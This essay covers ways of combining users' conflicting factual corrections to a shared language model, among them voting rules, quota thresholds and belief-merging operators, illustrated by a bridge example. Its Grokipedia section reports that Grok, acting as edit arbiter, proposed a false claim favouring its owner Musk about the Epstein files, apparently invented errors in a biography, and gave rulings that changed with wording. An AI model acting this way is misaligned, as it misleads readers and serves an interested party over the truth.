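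Only two of the seven users asked for 1903, though, and plurality voting would have chosen 1897. A median is a reasonable compromise if people are estimating the same quantity with errors in both directions. It makes less sense if one date comes from the city archive and another from a misprint. A median also requires values with a natural order, so it doesn't work for three rival names for the bridge's architect.

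### What voting on the premises costs

For linked facts like those about the bridge, the provider has to give something up. Slavkovik, writing for researchers on software agents, argues that people's judgments can be combined despite the impossibility theorems, but that there are too many ways to do it. These can give different answers, so somebody has to choose one that suits the problem.

One option is to vote only on the premises, here p and q, and infer the rest. Both pass by five votes to two, and the listing rule then gives r, so the result is 111. This method is quick to compute, and Endriss shows that it always produces a complete and coherent result when the number of participants is odd and the premises are the basic statements from which everything else on the agenda is built.

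The drawback is that the model outputs that the bridge has a listing, although most users asked for the opposite. This may be less objectionable than it sounds. Of the four users who reject r, two think that the bridge is too new and two think that its span has changed, but the users voted down each of these reasons by five to two. If we accept the counts on the premises, we have no reason left to reject r.

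That defence assumes that everyone worked out the listing from the date and the span. If some users instead looked the bridge up in the heritage register, their requests contain direct evidence about the listing, and voting on the premises discards it. The register might be the most reliable source anyone consulted. Premise voting can also reward users who lie about a premise to change a conclusion.

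Deciding what counts as a premise is also difficult. List and Pettit point out that there is no independent way to identify the premises, and one person's premise may be another's conclusion. A historian may see the listing as a consequence of the bridge's age, while someone reading the register may start from the listing to work out whether the span is original.

The order in which statements are decided can determine the result. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) studies rules that decide statements one at a time, with earlier decisions limiting later ones. The bridge profile gives three different outcomes, depending on which statement is decided last.

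| Decided last | Settled by majority | Settled by inference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | p, q | r | 111 |
| q | p, not-r | not-q | 100 |
| p | q, not-r | not-p | 010 |

In each case the votes on the last statement make no difference. If the provider settles the listing and the span first, the model's answer will be that the bridge opened in 1900 or later, contrary to what five of the seven users requested. Dietrich and List give a more troubling example, in which a government votes on whether to take action against a country and on whether only weapons of mass destruction would justify it. If the government settles both questions first, it can end up inferring from its own decision to act that the country has such weapons.

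A provider might settle each correction by majority vote as it arrives, keeping the model coherent with earlier decisions. The final answer may then depend on which error users happened to notice first. Dietrich and List prove that the order makes no difference only if voting on everything at once would produce a coherent set of statements that includes everything it implies. If all statements share one threshold, the bridge agenda meets this condition only if that threshold is unanimity.

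### What voting on the conclusion costs

The provider could instead count only the requests about r. It would then have the model answer that the bridge is not listed, by four votes to three, and would draw no conclusion about the date or the span. List and Pettit describe the corresponding procedure in a court, where each judge reasons privately and the court counts only the votes on liability.

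This follows the majority on one question and leaves the others unanswered. The outcomes 100, 010 and 000 all fit the decision, so the model can't explain why the bridge has no listing. A court in the same position can still release the defendant. But people ask a chatbot about the opening date far more directly than they ask a court about its reasons, and the provider has already received seven requests about that date.

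It also has to decide which statement is the conclusion. If the bridge's age affects its toll exemption as well as its listing, separate votes on the exemption and the listing can recreate the paradox.

### What a higher threshold costs

A provider can avoid contradictions by requiring more than a simple majority. Dietrich and List show that a single threshold of m supporters out of n users guarantees a coherent result exactly when

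m > n − n/z,

where z is the size of the largest minimal contradiction in the agenda. For the bridge, z is 3, so a statement needs the support of more than two thirds of the users. With seven users, this means at least five.

Among seven coherent users, p, q and not-r cannot each have at least five supporters. That would require at least fifteen acceptances, but no coherent user accepts all three statements, so there can be at most fourteen.

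At a threshold of five, p and q pass. But r has only three supporters and not-r has four, so the model leaves the listing undecided, even though p and q together entail r. Higher thresholds typically leave such gaps. Dietrich and List prove that, if an agenda has a minimal contradiction of three or more propositions, a single threshold must require unanimity to guarantee that the accepted propositions include everything on the agenda that they entail. Requiring unanimity, however, leaves most disputed questions open.

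After counting the requests, the provider can add the missing consequences. List and Pettit show that this keeps the result coherent but treats some statements differently from others. In the bridge example, all three statements are accepted (111), including r, which received only three of seven votes, as in premise voting.

Different statements can also have different thresholds. For each minimal contradiction with k members, the members' thresholds must add up to more than n(k − 1), which is 14 for {p, q, not-r}. A provider could set the threshold at four votes for p and four for q if it required all seven for not-r, since 4 + 4 + 7 = 15. The thresholds for the other statements must also meet the corresponding conditions. Such a rule makes it easy to accept the premises and very hard to deny the conclusion, so choosing it again means deciding which statements should take priority.

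The required support also rises as the rules behind the facts become more complicated. Suppose a listing also requires the owner's consent. The largest minimal contradiction now has four members, so a statement needs more than three quarters of the votes, or at least six of the seven. The five users who accept p are no longer enough, although nobody has learned anything new about the bridge's age.

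An undecided statement is a bigger problem for a language model than for a committee, which can postpone the decision. If someone asks the model about the listing, it will probably answer anyway, based on what it learned in training. If its old answer was not-r, and the rule accepts p and q but leaves r undecided, the model ends up at 110, the outcome that the higher threshold was supposed to prevent. The guarantee covers only the statements that the rule accepts, so the provider would still have to make the model infer r or answer "I don't know."

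### Living with the contradiction, or giving someone the casting vote

The provider could also keep all three majority answers even though they conflict. List and Pettit dismiss this option for groups because they find it hard to see how such judgments could guide action. It is more appealing for a chatbot, which often gets one question at a time, because a user who asks only about the date or only about the listing would still get the majority's answer. The conflict becomes a problem when someone asks why an old, unaltered bridge has no listing, or when a program uses all three answers to decide which repairs the owner may carry out.

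List and Pettit also discuss naming an authority who steps in only when the votes contradict one another, and whose decisions can be appealed. Most corrections would still follow the majority, and users would have equal weight except in cases the count can't settle. But the authority would need some basis for choosing between 111, 100 and 010, and the tallies alone don't provide one.

All these methods count the votes on p, q and r separately, so they lose the information that the users who accept p and reject r also reject q. A provider that keeps each user's judgments together can instead compare the four consistent combinations of judgments.

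## Merge whole sets of corrections under constraints

A merging operator starts from the outcomes that obey the constraint and returns whichever is closest to the users' requests. For the bridge, the candidates are 111, 100, 010 and 000. The incoherent majority result, 110, isn't a candidate, so no pattern of requests can produce it.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, review the theory that they and others built on this idea. They contrast merging, where no source has precedence, with belief revision, where new information takes precedence over old beliefs. Model editing usually resembles revision, because an edit is supposed to override the model's earlier answer, whereas merging treats the seven users as equals.

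According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, merging avoids the impossibility theorems about counting because it gives up independence, so the answer about one statement can depend on what users think about the others. Everaere and colleagues have an example that makes this look reasonable. Six people judge five facts, and also the statement that at least one of the five is false. All six accept that statement, four accept the first fact, and five accept each of the other facts. The majorities contradict one another, and the obvious repair is to drop the first fact, which has the least support. If instead the four people who accept the first fact accept all five and deny that any is false, while the other two do the opposite, the majorities are coherent and the first fact should stand. The first fact has the same four supporters in both cases, so a rule that uses only the votes on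 that fact can't drop it in one case and keep it in the other.

Independence also helps to protect a rule against insincere requests, so giving it up has a cost.

### The postulates

Let Δ_μ(E) be the result of merging the profile E under the constraint μ. Konieczny and Pino Pérez require nine properties of it, which they call postulates and number from IC0 to IC8:

- IC0: the result obeys the constraint, or Δ_μ(E) ⊨ μ.
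- IC1: if the constraint is free of contradiction, so is the result.
- IC2: if all the bases and the constraint can be true together, the result is exactly their conjunction.
- IC3: only the logical content of the bases and the constraint matters, not their wording.
- IC4: if two bases each obey the constraint, the result of merging them is compatible with both or with neither.
- IC5 and IC6: if the results for two groups share some outcomes, the result for the combined group is exactly those shared outcomes.
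- IC7 and IC8: if a tighter constraint still permits some of the selected outcomes, the new result is exactly those.

A merge that satisfies IC2 can produce answers that no single user knows. Suppose two users report that a bridge opened before 1900 or keeps its original span, and a third reports that it opened before 1900 or has lost that span. No user says outright that the bridge opened before 1900, so counting the requests that make this claim gives zero. But the three reports can all be true only if the bridge did open before 1900, so every operator that satisfies IC2 returns that claim. Everaere and colleagues use a case of this form to show how much information is lost when people may answer only a fixed list of questions.

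IC4 is more doubtful. If one user asks for 1897 and another for 1903, the result must leave both dates open or exclude both. This is fair when nothing else is known about the two users, but unhelpful when one of them has better evidence, such as a photograph of the foundation stone. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016), in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, leave IC4 out for a different reason: it excludes sensible compromises. In their example, Anne ranks four travel routes from best to worst. Bob prefers the route she likes least and doesn't care about the other three. Anne's favourite is a natural choice for the pair, but IC4 excludes it because it is the first choice of only one of them.

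Konieczny and Pino Pérez also proved that an operator satisfies all nine postulates exactly when it ranks the outcomes for each profile by plausibility, subject to six conditions, and returns the highest-ranked outcomes that the constraint permits. The ranking covers all outcomes, including the forbidden ones. One of the six conditions is that if one group finds 111 at least as plausible as 100, and another group finds it strictly more plausible, the two groups together must rank 111 higher.

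### Distances for the seven users

The usual way to get such a ranking is to measure distances, in three steps:

1. Choose a distance between two outcomes. The Hamming distance is the number of statements on which they differ, so 111 and 100 are 2 apart.
2. Define the distance from an outcome ω to a base K as the distance from ω to the nearest outcome that fits K, or d(ω, K) = min d(ω, ω′) over all ω′ that make K true.
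3. Combine the distances to all users' bases into one number or list, and return the permitted outcomes for which it is smallest.

For the seven users, the first two steps give the distances in the middle columns below. The last three columns show different ways to combine them.

| Outcome | To 111 (3 users) | To 100 (2 users) | To 010 (2 users) | Sum | Maximum | In descending order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
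| 111 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The sum rule returns 111, so the model would say that the bridge is old, has its original span and is listed. The forbidden outcome 110, which is the result of majority voting on each statement, would have scored 7, lower than any of these totals. Majority voting on each statement always minimizes the sum of Hamming distances to complete bases. The sum rule therefore agrees with the majorities when they are coherent, and otherwise picks the allowed outcome with the lowest total.

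The result is the same as voting on the premises, but nobody had to decide which statements were premises. Two more users with the base 100 would overturn it, raising the total for 111 to 12 and leaving the total for 100 at 10. With only one user for each of the three bases, as in the original court case, 111, 100 and 010 tie at 4. The operator then returns all three, and the provider needs another rule to break the tie.

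The maximum rule scores each outcome only by its distance from the user who is furthest from it. Outcomes 111, 100 and 010 tie, so apart from the listing rule, the merged result is only "p or q". A model that followed it could output that the bridge is old or has its original span, but not which. The tie would remain even if a million people asked for 111.

The maximum rule breaks IC6 because it ignores the number of users. Merging two of the users who hold 111 gives 111, and merging the other five gives the three-way tie. The only outcome these results share is 111, so IC6 requires the combined group to get 111 alone, but the maximum rule still returns all three. Konieczny and Pino Pérez therefore call it only a quasi-merging operator.

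Their replacement, the ordered maximum, sorts each outcome's distances from largest to smallest and prefers the outcome with the smaller distance at the first entry where the lists differ. The lists for 111 and 100 first differ at the fifth entry, where 111 has a 0 and 100 has a 2, so 111 wins. This operator satisfies all nine postulates.

### The majority and the worst-off user

The sum rule is a majority operator, which means that any group's view prevails if the profile contains enough copies of that group. The ordered maximum is an arbitration operator, which favours outcomes in the middle to avoid leaving anyone too far from the result.

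Both rules return 111 for the seven users, but they can give different results. Suppose three users hold 100 and two hold 010. The total distance is 4 for 100 and 5 for 000, so the sum rule returns 100. The ordered maximum returns 000, because it is only 1 away from every user, while 100 is 2 away from two of them. The model would then describe the bridge as newer, altered and unlisted, a combination that none of the five users asked for and that each thinks is wrong on one point.

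The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more appealing example of arbitration. Two friends want to give an acquaintance both a book and a dinner, and a third wants to give neither. Arbitration would have them give one of the two, so that each friend is equally dissatisfied. This works for presents because the friends share the cost and the disappointment, but the truth about a bridge doesn't tend to lie halfway between users' opinions. According to the entry, combining judgments should aim at the right decision rather than a fair distribution of dissatisfaction.

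Arbitration makes more sense when users are equally reliable and each may be partly right. In another example from the entry, one financial expert expects four shares to rise and another expects all four to fall. The result of Konieczny and Pino Pérez's arbitration operator is that exactly two will rise, but it doesn't specify which two. This may be a reasonable guess if we have no reason to trust either expert more, but it is a poor basis for answering a question about any one share.

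### What the distance counts

Merging whole bases makes the result less sensitive to the provider's choice of questions. Two statements can be true or false in four combinations, and Everaere and colleagues describe four people who each believe a different one. If a committee votes on only three of the combinations, it rejects each by three votes to one and must conclude that the fourth is true, although three of the four people reject that one too. Under the sum rule, all four combinations are equally close to the group's beliefs, so the merge gives no conclusion, whichever questions the committee asks.

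However, the result still depends on which facts appear in the bases. Suppose listed bridges, and no others, get a toll exemption, a tax break and a plaque, and every user's base mentions all three. A disagreement about the listing now counts four times. The total for the old, unaltered and listed bridge rises to 20, while the totals for the outcomes based on 100 and 010 rise only to 19, so the answer changes even though nobody has learned anything about the bridge.

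Duddy and Piggins, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, object to this double counting. Users who disagree about the span of an old bridge must also disagree about its listing, so the Hamming distance counts one dispute twice. They propose counting the smallest number of coherent changes that turn one outcome into the other. By this measure, 111 is 1 away from 100, and 100 is 2 away from 010. The totals become 4 for 111, 7 each for 100 and 010, and 10 for 000. For this agenda, the sum rule then always agrees with a vote on the date and the span alone, so it shares premise voting's drawback if some users consulted the heritage register.

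Missing statements cause a different problem. Suppose the three users who hold 111 mention only p and q, perhaps because they think the listing is obvious. Their base {p, q} fits both 110 and 111. Since 110 is only 1 away from 100 and from 010, the totals for 100 and 010 fall from 10 to 7, while 111 stays at 8. The model would then output that the bridge is unlisted, because the largest group left out something that follows from what it said. If the other four users also leave out the listing, 111 wins again, with a total of 4 against 7.

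Konieczny, Marquis and Schwind point out that existing operators use every outcome that fits a base, even those that break the constraint, and argue that this doesn't suit every case. The alternative is to apply the constraint to each base during merging. Only 111 then fits the base {p, q}, and the totals return to 8, 10 and 10. This seems better for correction requests, which usually cover only one or two statements, but it counts a user who has never heard of the listing rule as supporting the listing.

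### Merging a pile of separate statements

Other operators work on the statements themselves. They pool everyone's statements and find the maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent with the constraint but would no longer be if any other statement from the pool were added. The operators accept whatever follows from every such subset. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007) compare several versions in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, including one that keeps only the subsets with the most statements.

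The seven users' combined requests contain p, q, r and their negations. They have four maximal selections, one for each coherent outcome, including 000. Only the listing rule follows from all four, so the seven requests add no information to the model.

Now suppose each user joins their three statements with "and" and sends them as one. The pile then contains three statements, any two of which are incompatible, so each is a maximal selection by itself. All three imply "p or q", so the model learns at least that. The operator can no longer combine one user's not-p with another user's not-q to form 000, as was possible when the statements were separate.

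Splitting a request can also make the result more informative. In an example from Everaere and colleagues, one person claims that a and b are both true, and another denies that both are. If the first person sends "a and b" as a single statement, the result includes neither person's statement. If they send a and b separately, every maximal selection contains at least one of them, so the result is "a or b".

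This breaks IC3, because the two ways of writing the request have the same logical content. In a shared model, the user may not choose between them. Editing methods like CollabEdit work with separate triples, so software that prepares requests for editing would probably split the request however the user wrote it.

The pile also contains only one copy of each statement, with no record of who sent it. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, three of four medical experts say a vaccine is effective and one says it isn't, but this method can't decide between the two claims.

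It is simple and can handle users who contradict themselves. The distance method can't use a contradictory base, because no outcome satisfies it. Konieczny, Lang and Marquis developed operators that combine the approaches by first extracting what they can from each contradictory base, then merging the results by distance.

### An impossibility theorem for graded beliefs

A base records what a user believes but not what they would believe if those beliefs turned out to be wrong. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez replace it with an epistemic state, which adds information such as a ranking of all outcomes by plausibility. Two users may both believe 111, while one considers 100 the next most plausible outcome and the other considers it the least plausible.

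They then ask whether merging has its own version of Arrow's theorem. They keep the basic postulates about obeying the constraint, ignoring its wording and responding sensibly when it becomes tighter. They also assume at least two basic statements, and add three conditions:

- Standard domain: a user may hold any ranking of any three outcomes, including rankings with ties.
- Pareto: if every user ranks one outcome above another, so does the group.
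- Independence: the group's ranking of two outcomes depends only on how the users rank those two.

They prove that any operator with these properties has a dictator in every finite group. The proof shows that if a coalition can impose its view on one pair of outcomes, it can do so on every pair, much as in the theorem about three dates.

"Dictator" has a weak meaning here. If the dictator ranks 111 above 100, the group must do the same, but if the dictator ranks them equally, the group may still prefer one. The merged beliefs therefore imply the dictator's beliefs and may be more specific. For example, a rule could copy one user's ranking and break any ties by a fixed order of the outcomes, except when that user is the only participant. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions, but its result can differ from the dictator's beliefs.

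The sum and maximum rules can also be applied to rankings by combining an outcome's positions instead of its distances. These versions satisfy standard domain and Pareto, and they have no dictator because they treat all users alike, so they must violate independence. For example, if a user ranks 111 just above 100 and then moves 010 between them, the gap between 111 and 100 grows from one position to two, which can change how the group ranks the two outcomes.

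### Why plain lists of facts are different

The theorem requires a standard domain, and plain lists of facts may not provide enough different rankings to meet that requirement. For example, two statements, one about the bridge's date and one about its span, have four possible outcomes. A consistent list of facts leaves some of these outcomes open and excludes the rest, so there are fifteen such lists. An operator turns each list into one ranking, with the outcomes that the list leaves open at the top.

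Any three of the four outcomes can be ranked with a single winner in nine ways, since there are three possible winners and three ways to arrange the other two, including a tie. But only seven lists can produce such a ranking. For each of the three outcomes, one list leaves open only that outcome and another leaves open that outcome and the fourth. The seventh list leaves open only the fourth. At least two of the nine rankings are therefore missing, so standard domain fails.

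Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez prove this result for two statements and conclude that plain formulas are too limited for their theorem. But the counting argument doesn't extend to larger vocabularies, because three statements already give 255 lists, easily enough for nine rankings. The theorem might still apply to an operator designed to produce every ranking from such lists. The result therefore gives a provider little assurance about a shared model, which covers far more than two facts.

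### Does a language model resemble a list or a ranking?

Correction requests are close to plain lists. Someone who writes that the bridge opened in 1897 rarely adds a second-best guess. A language model is more like a ranking, because it gives some probability to every possible answer. It may give 1897 a higher probability than 1903, and both a far higher probability than 1750. The comparison isn't exact, because the theory assumes a fixed ranking, while a model's ranking can change with the wording of the question.

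If the provider merges the requests first and then edits the model once, the inputs are lists. If it combines separately edited copies of the model, as in CollabEdit, the inputs are more like rankings. If the combined model had to meet all the theorem's conditions, it would have to rank one answer above another wherever one particular party's copy did.

This extrapolates from logic to neural networks. Adding changes to weights differs from merging rankings, and it would probably break independence anyway. Averaging the copies' probabilities would certainly break it, because an average depends on how strongly each copy prefers an answer, not only on which answer it prefers. Averaging would be a reasonable way to avoid a dictator if the probabilities reliably measured confidence.

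The provider must also decide whether to count the model's existing answer. If that answer is 100 and it counts as an eighth user's, the totals for 111 and 100 are both 10, and the sum rule produces a tie. One vote is an arbitrary weight for an answer that may come from thousands of documents or from a single mistaken web page. The postulates don't help choose a better weight, since they treat all sources as equally reliable.

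### A share for the minority

Under the sum rule, a minority can lose every dispute, while the ordered maximum can give a single user as much influence as several opponents. *Proportional Belief Merging* (Haret, Lackner and colleagues, 2020) proposes operators meant to fall between these two outcomes. They draw on a method for electing committees that gives larger groups more seats but still gives smaller groups some.

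Suppose a town will list four of eight bridges. Three users say it will list bridges 1 to 4, and a fourth says it will list 5 to 8. The table shows five possible answers. Their distances and scores come from an example of the same form by Haret and colleagues.

| Majority's bridges | Minority's bridges | Sum of distances | Distances in descending order | Proportional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
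| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 6, 6, 6, 2 | 4.83 |
| 0 | 4 | 24 | 8, 8, 8, 0 | 2.08 |

The sum rule gives the majority all four places, and the ordered maximum gives each side two. The proportional score gives a user 1 point for the first of their bridges on the list, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and 1/4 for the fourth. A fourth bridge for the majority would add 1/4 for each of three users, or 0.75, while a first bridge for the minority would add 1. The highest-scoring list therefore has three of the majority's bridges and one of the minority's.

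This score counts only the statements that users accept, which is a problem for factual corrections. If one user accepts a statement and another rejects it, the operator favors the first, because only accepting the statement can earn points. This violates IC4. A version that penalizes unwanted statements fixes this, but Haret and colleagues prove that any operator that extends the committee method in this way must violate IC2. Its result may therefore differ from what the users agree on, even when their requests are compatible.

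They also propose the harmonic Hamming operator, which gives the same diminishing points for every statement on which a user and an outcome agree, whether both accept it or both reject it. It satisfies all nine postulates and a form of proportionality that counts agreement on rejected statements. This form is incompatible with the one used for committees. The operator also favours the list with three of the majority's bridges and one of the minority's. For the original seven users, it returns 111, with a score of 9.5 against about 8.7 for 100 and 010.

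A proportional share is easier to defend when users are choosing what to include, such as which bridges a travel guide should mention. If the question is which bridges the town will list, and the majority has named all four correctly, giving the minority a proportional share guarantees an error. The minority may know something the majority doesn't, which justifies examining its evidence but not giving it a quarter of the answers.

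### The cost of finding the closest outcome

In the bridge example, a provider can find the best outcome by checking four candidates. Each additional statement can double that number, so fifty unconstrained statements have more than a quadrillion possible outcomes. A good algorithm needn't check them all, but the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that merging by Hamming distance has high computational complexity, as does the Kemeny rule, a similar method for combining rankings. Haret and colleagues find that their proportional operators fall into complexity classes similar to those of established operators.

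The average-voter rule takes less computation because it considers only the sets of judgments that users actually submitted. It returns the one with the smallest total distance to the others, which for the bridge is 111. The rule suits a committee whose members all answer the same questions, but a shared model receives requests about thousands of unrelated facts, and any single user's base probably covers only a few of them.

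Under the sum rule, the provider can merge unrelated facts separately. If no constraint or user's request links a bridge to a tunnel, the Hamming distances for the two add up, so merging the facts about each separately gives the same result as merging them together. The provider can also skip the search when every user has given complete answers and the majorities are coherent. The ordered maximum doesn't allow separate merging because it compares users' total losses, so a user whose corrections about the tunnel were rejected may have more influence over the model's answers about the bridge.

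## The provider decides

Counting and merging give the seven users' requests equal weight. An arbiter, who accepts or rejects requests on the provider's behalf, can instead weigh the evidence for each one. If one user attaches a scan of the heritage register and the other six attach nothing, the arbiter can decide based on the scan, whatever the other six asked for.

The arbiter may need only one or two documents to settle the facts about the bridge. If the register includes the bridge, r is true, so p and q are also true under the listing rule, and the arbiter can accept 111 without checking anything else. If the register doesn't include it, 100, 010 and 000 remain possible, and a photograph of traffic crossing the bridge in 1898 would leave only 100.

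An arbiter can also consider information that a vote count leaves out. It can count five users who copied the same date from the same website as one piece of evidence. If a user denies that the bridge has its original span, the arbiter can ask whether they mean the deck. When it accepts a correction to the opening date, it can check the listing too, so that the model's answers stay consistent. It can be required to explain its decisions, which nobody can demand of a majority of anonymous accounts.

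Mitchell's estimate was thousands of updates a day, and a person takes longer to check a heritage register than to add one to a count. A provider therefore has an obvious motive to give this work to another model.

### Why the impossibility theorems allow an arbiter

The theorems about counting concern rules that combine users' requests into a collective outcome, but an arbiter who decides from documents alone doesn't combine them. If the documents support 100, the outcome is 100 whatever the seven users send. This constant rule works for every profile, treats all users alike and always gives a coherent result, so it has three of the four properties in List and Pettit's theorem. It lacks the fourth, systematicity, because if all seven users sent 111, p and q would have the same supporters, but the arbiter would accept p and reject q.

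The rule also trivially satisfies Dietrich and List's independence condition, because no votes affect any answer. It violates unanimity, since seven users who all ask for 111 still get 100. This may be right for a fact about a bridge, because all seven could be wrong, but it would be hard to defend if they were choosing where to have dinner.

Whether this makes the arbiter a dictator depends on how we describe the group. In the theorems, a dictator is one of the participants, and the arbiter isn't one of the seven users. If the provider counted the arbiter's beliefs as an eighth base and always followed them, the rule would be a dictatorship in the theorems' sense. The model's answers would be the same either way, so the label matters less than whether the arbiter knows enough about bridges and whether anyone can find its mistakes and get them reversed.

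Majority voting can also produce an incoherent result when the arbiter's sources disagree. Suppose an archive supports 111, a newspaper 100 and a guidebook 010. If the arbiter accepts whatever most of the sources support, statement by statement, it arrives at 110. It can instead rank the sources, accept everything in the best one, and use the others only to fill gaps. Ranking sources is easier to justify than ranking users, because a guidebook doesn't have to count as much as an archive. The result is coherent, but if the ranking is wrong, the model will give wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

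### Grok as the arbiter of Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) has tried this on a large scale with its online encyclopedia, Grokipedia. The company's chatbot, Grok, writes the articles and decides whether to accept readers' suggestions. The encyclopedia is shared text, so making an accepted change means rewriting a passage, which is much easier than changing a model's weights.

Grokipedia launched on October 27, 2025 with roughly 885,000 articles, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Readers couldn't change the articles at first. Within weeks, version 0.2 let them highlight a passage, describe the change they wanted and add supporting sources. Each suggestion starts as "in review". Grok then approves or rejects it, and an approved suggestion should end up as "implemented". Each article has a log of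 the suggestions and Grok's decisions.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected these decisions from October 2025 through January 2026. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (February 2026) reports that Grok accepted 70% of the suggestions from people and about two thirds of its own. Grok's own suggestions increased sharply in December and came to make up more than three quarters of the total. Using the same data, DiResta and Robertson report a median decision time of roughly three minutes.

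Three minutes is fast enough to handle the volume that Mitchell described. Whether the acceptance rate is too high or too low depends on how many suggestions were correct, and the Tow Center's figures don't include that count. Grok's acceptance rate for its own suggestions shows that it doesn't approve everything it proposes. For example, it suggested adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's entry that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the addition as a minor personal conflict.

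The arrangement also lets Grok decide cases in which its owner, Musk, has an interest. On January 31, 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, although files released the day before mentioned him several times. CJR reports that it isn't clear how much Musk can influence Grok's decisions, and that xAI's representatives could not be reached for comment.

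### Decisions stop in April

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks. They wondered at first whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted an easy update saying that SpaceX had begun selling its shares to the public on June 12. Other users had already asked for the same update, some the day after the sale, and nobody had received a decision.

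The researchers then looked for pages that people were likely to be correcting. Grokipedia doesn't rank its pages publicly, but its search box lists the most-viewed titles that contain a given word. They entered the 10,000 most common title words and found more than 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, with 225,496 suggestions between them. The sample leans towards popular pages, which should have made it easier to find recent decisions.

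The researchers found essentially no approved suggestions after April 24. On the entry for ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions submitted that day, and everything submitted later was still in review. The entry for a second-division football club had the same gap as the largest political entries. In total, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. To check whether Grok was changing articles outside the visible queue, the researchers compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found the same text in every pair.

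Grok's own suggestions had stopped earlier, in stages between March and mid-April. Until then, the company's automated systems had supplied 57.8% of all suggestions in the sample. After April, people still sent an average of 216 suggestions a week, and nothing on the site indicated that these were going unread. One frequent contributor wrote in June that someone from xAI had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would end.

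DiResta and Robertson doubt that spam caused the halt, because 97% of the submissions were tagged as factual updates, and Grok had been approving or implementing 76.5% of those before April. But the tag only identifies the kind of change, so a false claim can carry it too. Decisions stopped on every kind of page at about the same time, which is stronger evidence against spam.

Thirteen accounts sent 42.6% of all human suggestions to Grokipedia, or nearly 40,000. The busiest proposed more than 8,000 corrections on 4,000 pages, while more than half of all contributors sent only one suggestion. If Grokipedia had decided by counting requests, those 13 accounts could have determined the content of many pages. An arbiter that judges each request on its evidence is supposed to prevent this, and the volume of their requests would matter only if repetition influences its judgement.

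### A record that changed afterwards

A user whose correction fails needs to know what the arbiter decided and why. Grokipedia's logs were the main way to find out, but DiResta and Robertson discovered that past entries had changed. Many suggestions the Tow Center had recorded as accepted now appeared as rejected.

The cause was probably technical. Each suggestion is attached to the passage the reader highlighted. On March 14, 2026, the company seems to have rewritten the encyclopedia in bulk, which removed many of those passages. The logging system then relabelled the attached suggestions as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found." For the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, the Tow Center's archive has ten approved suggestions from the first week of editing. The live site later showed nine of them as rejected, although the article appeared to contain the changes.

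So a user could see a rejection next to a correction that Grok had accepted and carried out. An acceptance rate computed from the live logs would also be too low. Another public record, a page that displayed edits as they happened, had already stopped working. The Tow Center had used it to collect its data. The page worked on January 12 but returned an error by March 5.

Adair's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026) reports that Grokipedia began to process edits again in late September 2026. IT之家's Chinese news report *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) describes version 0.3, which followed by October 1. Its redesigned page of live edits shows more recent changes at once, which restores some of what outsiders had lost.

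The articles were still unreliable in November. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in the entry about him, which was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Grok seemed to have invented seven of them. Another entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Adair was unusually well placed to check his own biography, but one biography can't establish an error rate for millions of articles.

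### Opposite rulings on the same question

An arbiter that gives different answers to the same request loses much of its advantage over a vote. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, a December 2025 report by Hart, describes such a case on Musk's page. The entry quoted a remark linking the fall of Rome to low birth rates. One reader suggested checking whether the remark was true, and Grok rejected this as unnecessary. Grok later accepted a similar request that another reader had worded differently, and added the kind of information it had called unnecessary.

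If wording decides the outcome, a persistent user can rephrase a request until it passes. Hart doesn't report how often this happens, and the two requests weren't identical, so a careful editor might have had a reason to treat them differently. A provider could measure the problem by sending its arbiter many pairs of requests that differ only in wording and counting the pairs that get different decisions.

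On the same page, readers disagreed about which name and pronouns to use for Musk's daughter Vivian, who is transgender. Grok ruled on one passage at a time, and the page ended up with a mixture. Each ruling may have had a reason, but no reason could support the combination. One-by-one overwriting produced 110 for the bridge in the same way. A single arbiter helps with coherence only if it looks at the other passages before it decides.

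Hart also found requests that Grok handled well. It rejected several readers' requests to understate how many people died in the Holocaust.

### Wikipedia's public disputes

Wikipedia leaves most such decisions to its contributors. Anyone can edit most pages directly, and anyone who disagrees with an edit can revert it, restoring the earlier text. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Grokipedia, where one language model reviews every proposed edit. Readers can inspect the edits and reverts from a disagreement on Wikipedia, whereas Grokipedia resolves disagreements while generating the text and shows readers a single account.

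In a dispute over the bridge, one editor might write 1897 and another replace it with 1903. They would argue on the article's public talk page, where other editors could join in with sources. 404 Media describes the rules for these arguments as byzantine and the product of millions of earlier disputes. The page history records who made each change and when, and readers can compare any two versions.

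Some volunteers still have special powers. Administrators, whom the community selects through a review or an election, can block accounts and restrict who may edit a page. They had protected the pages on Hitler and the Second World War that Hart compared, and had given their reasons in public logs. He could find no sign of similar protection on Grokipedia.

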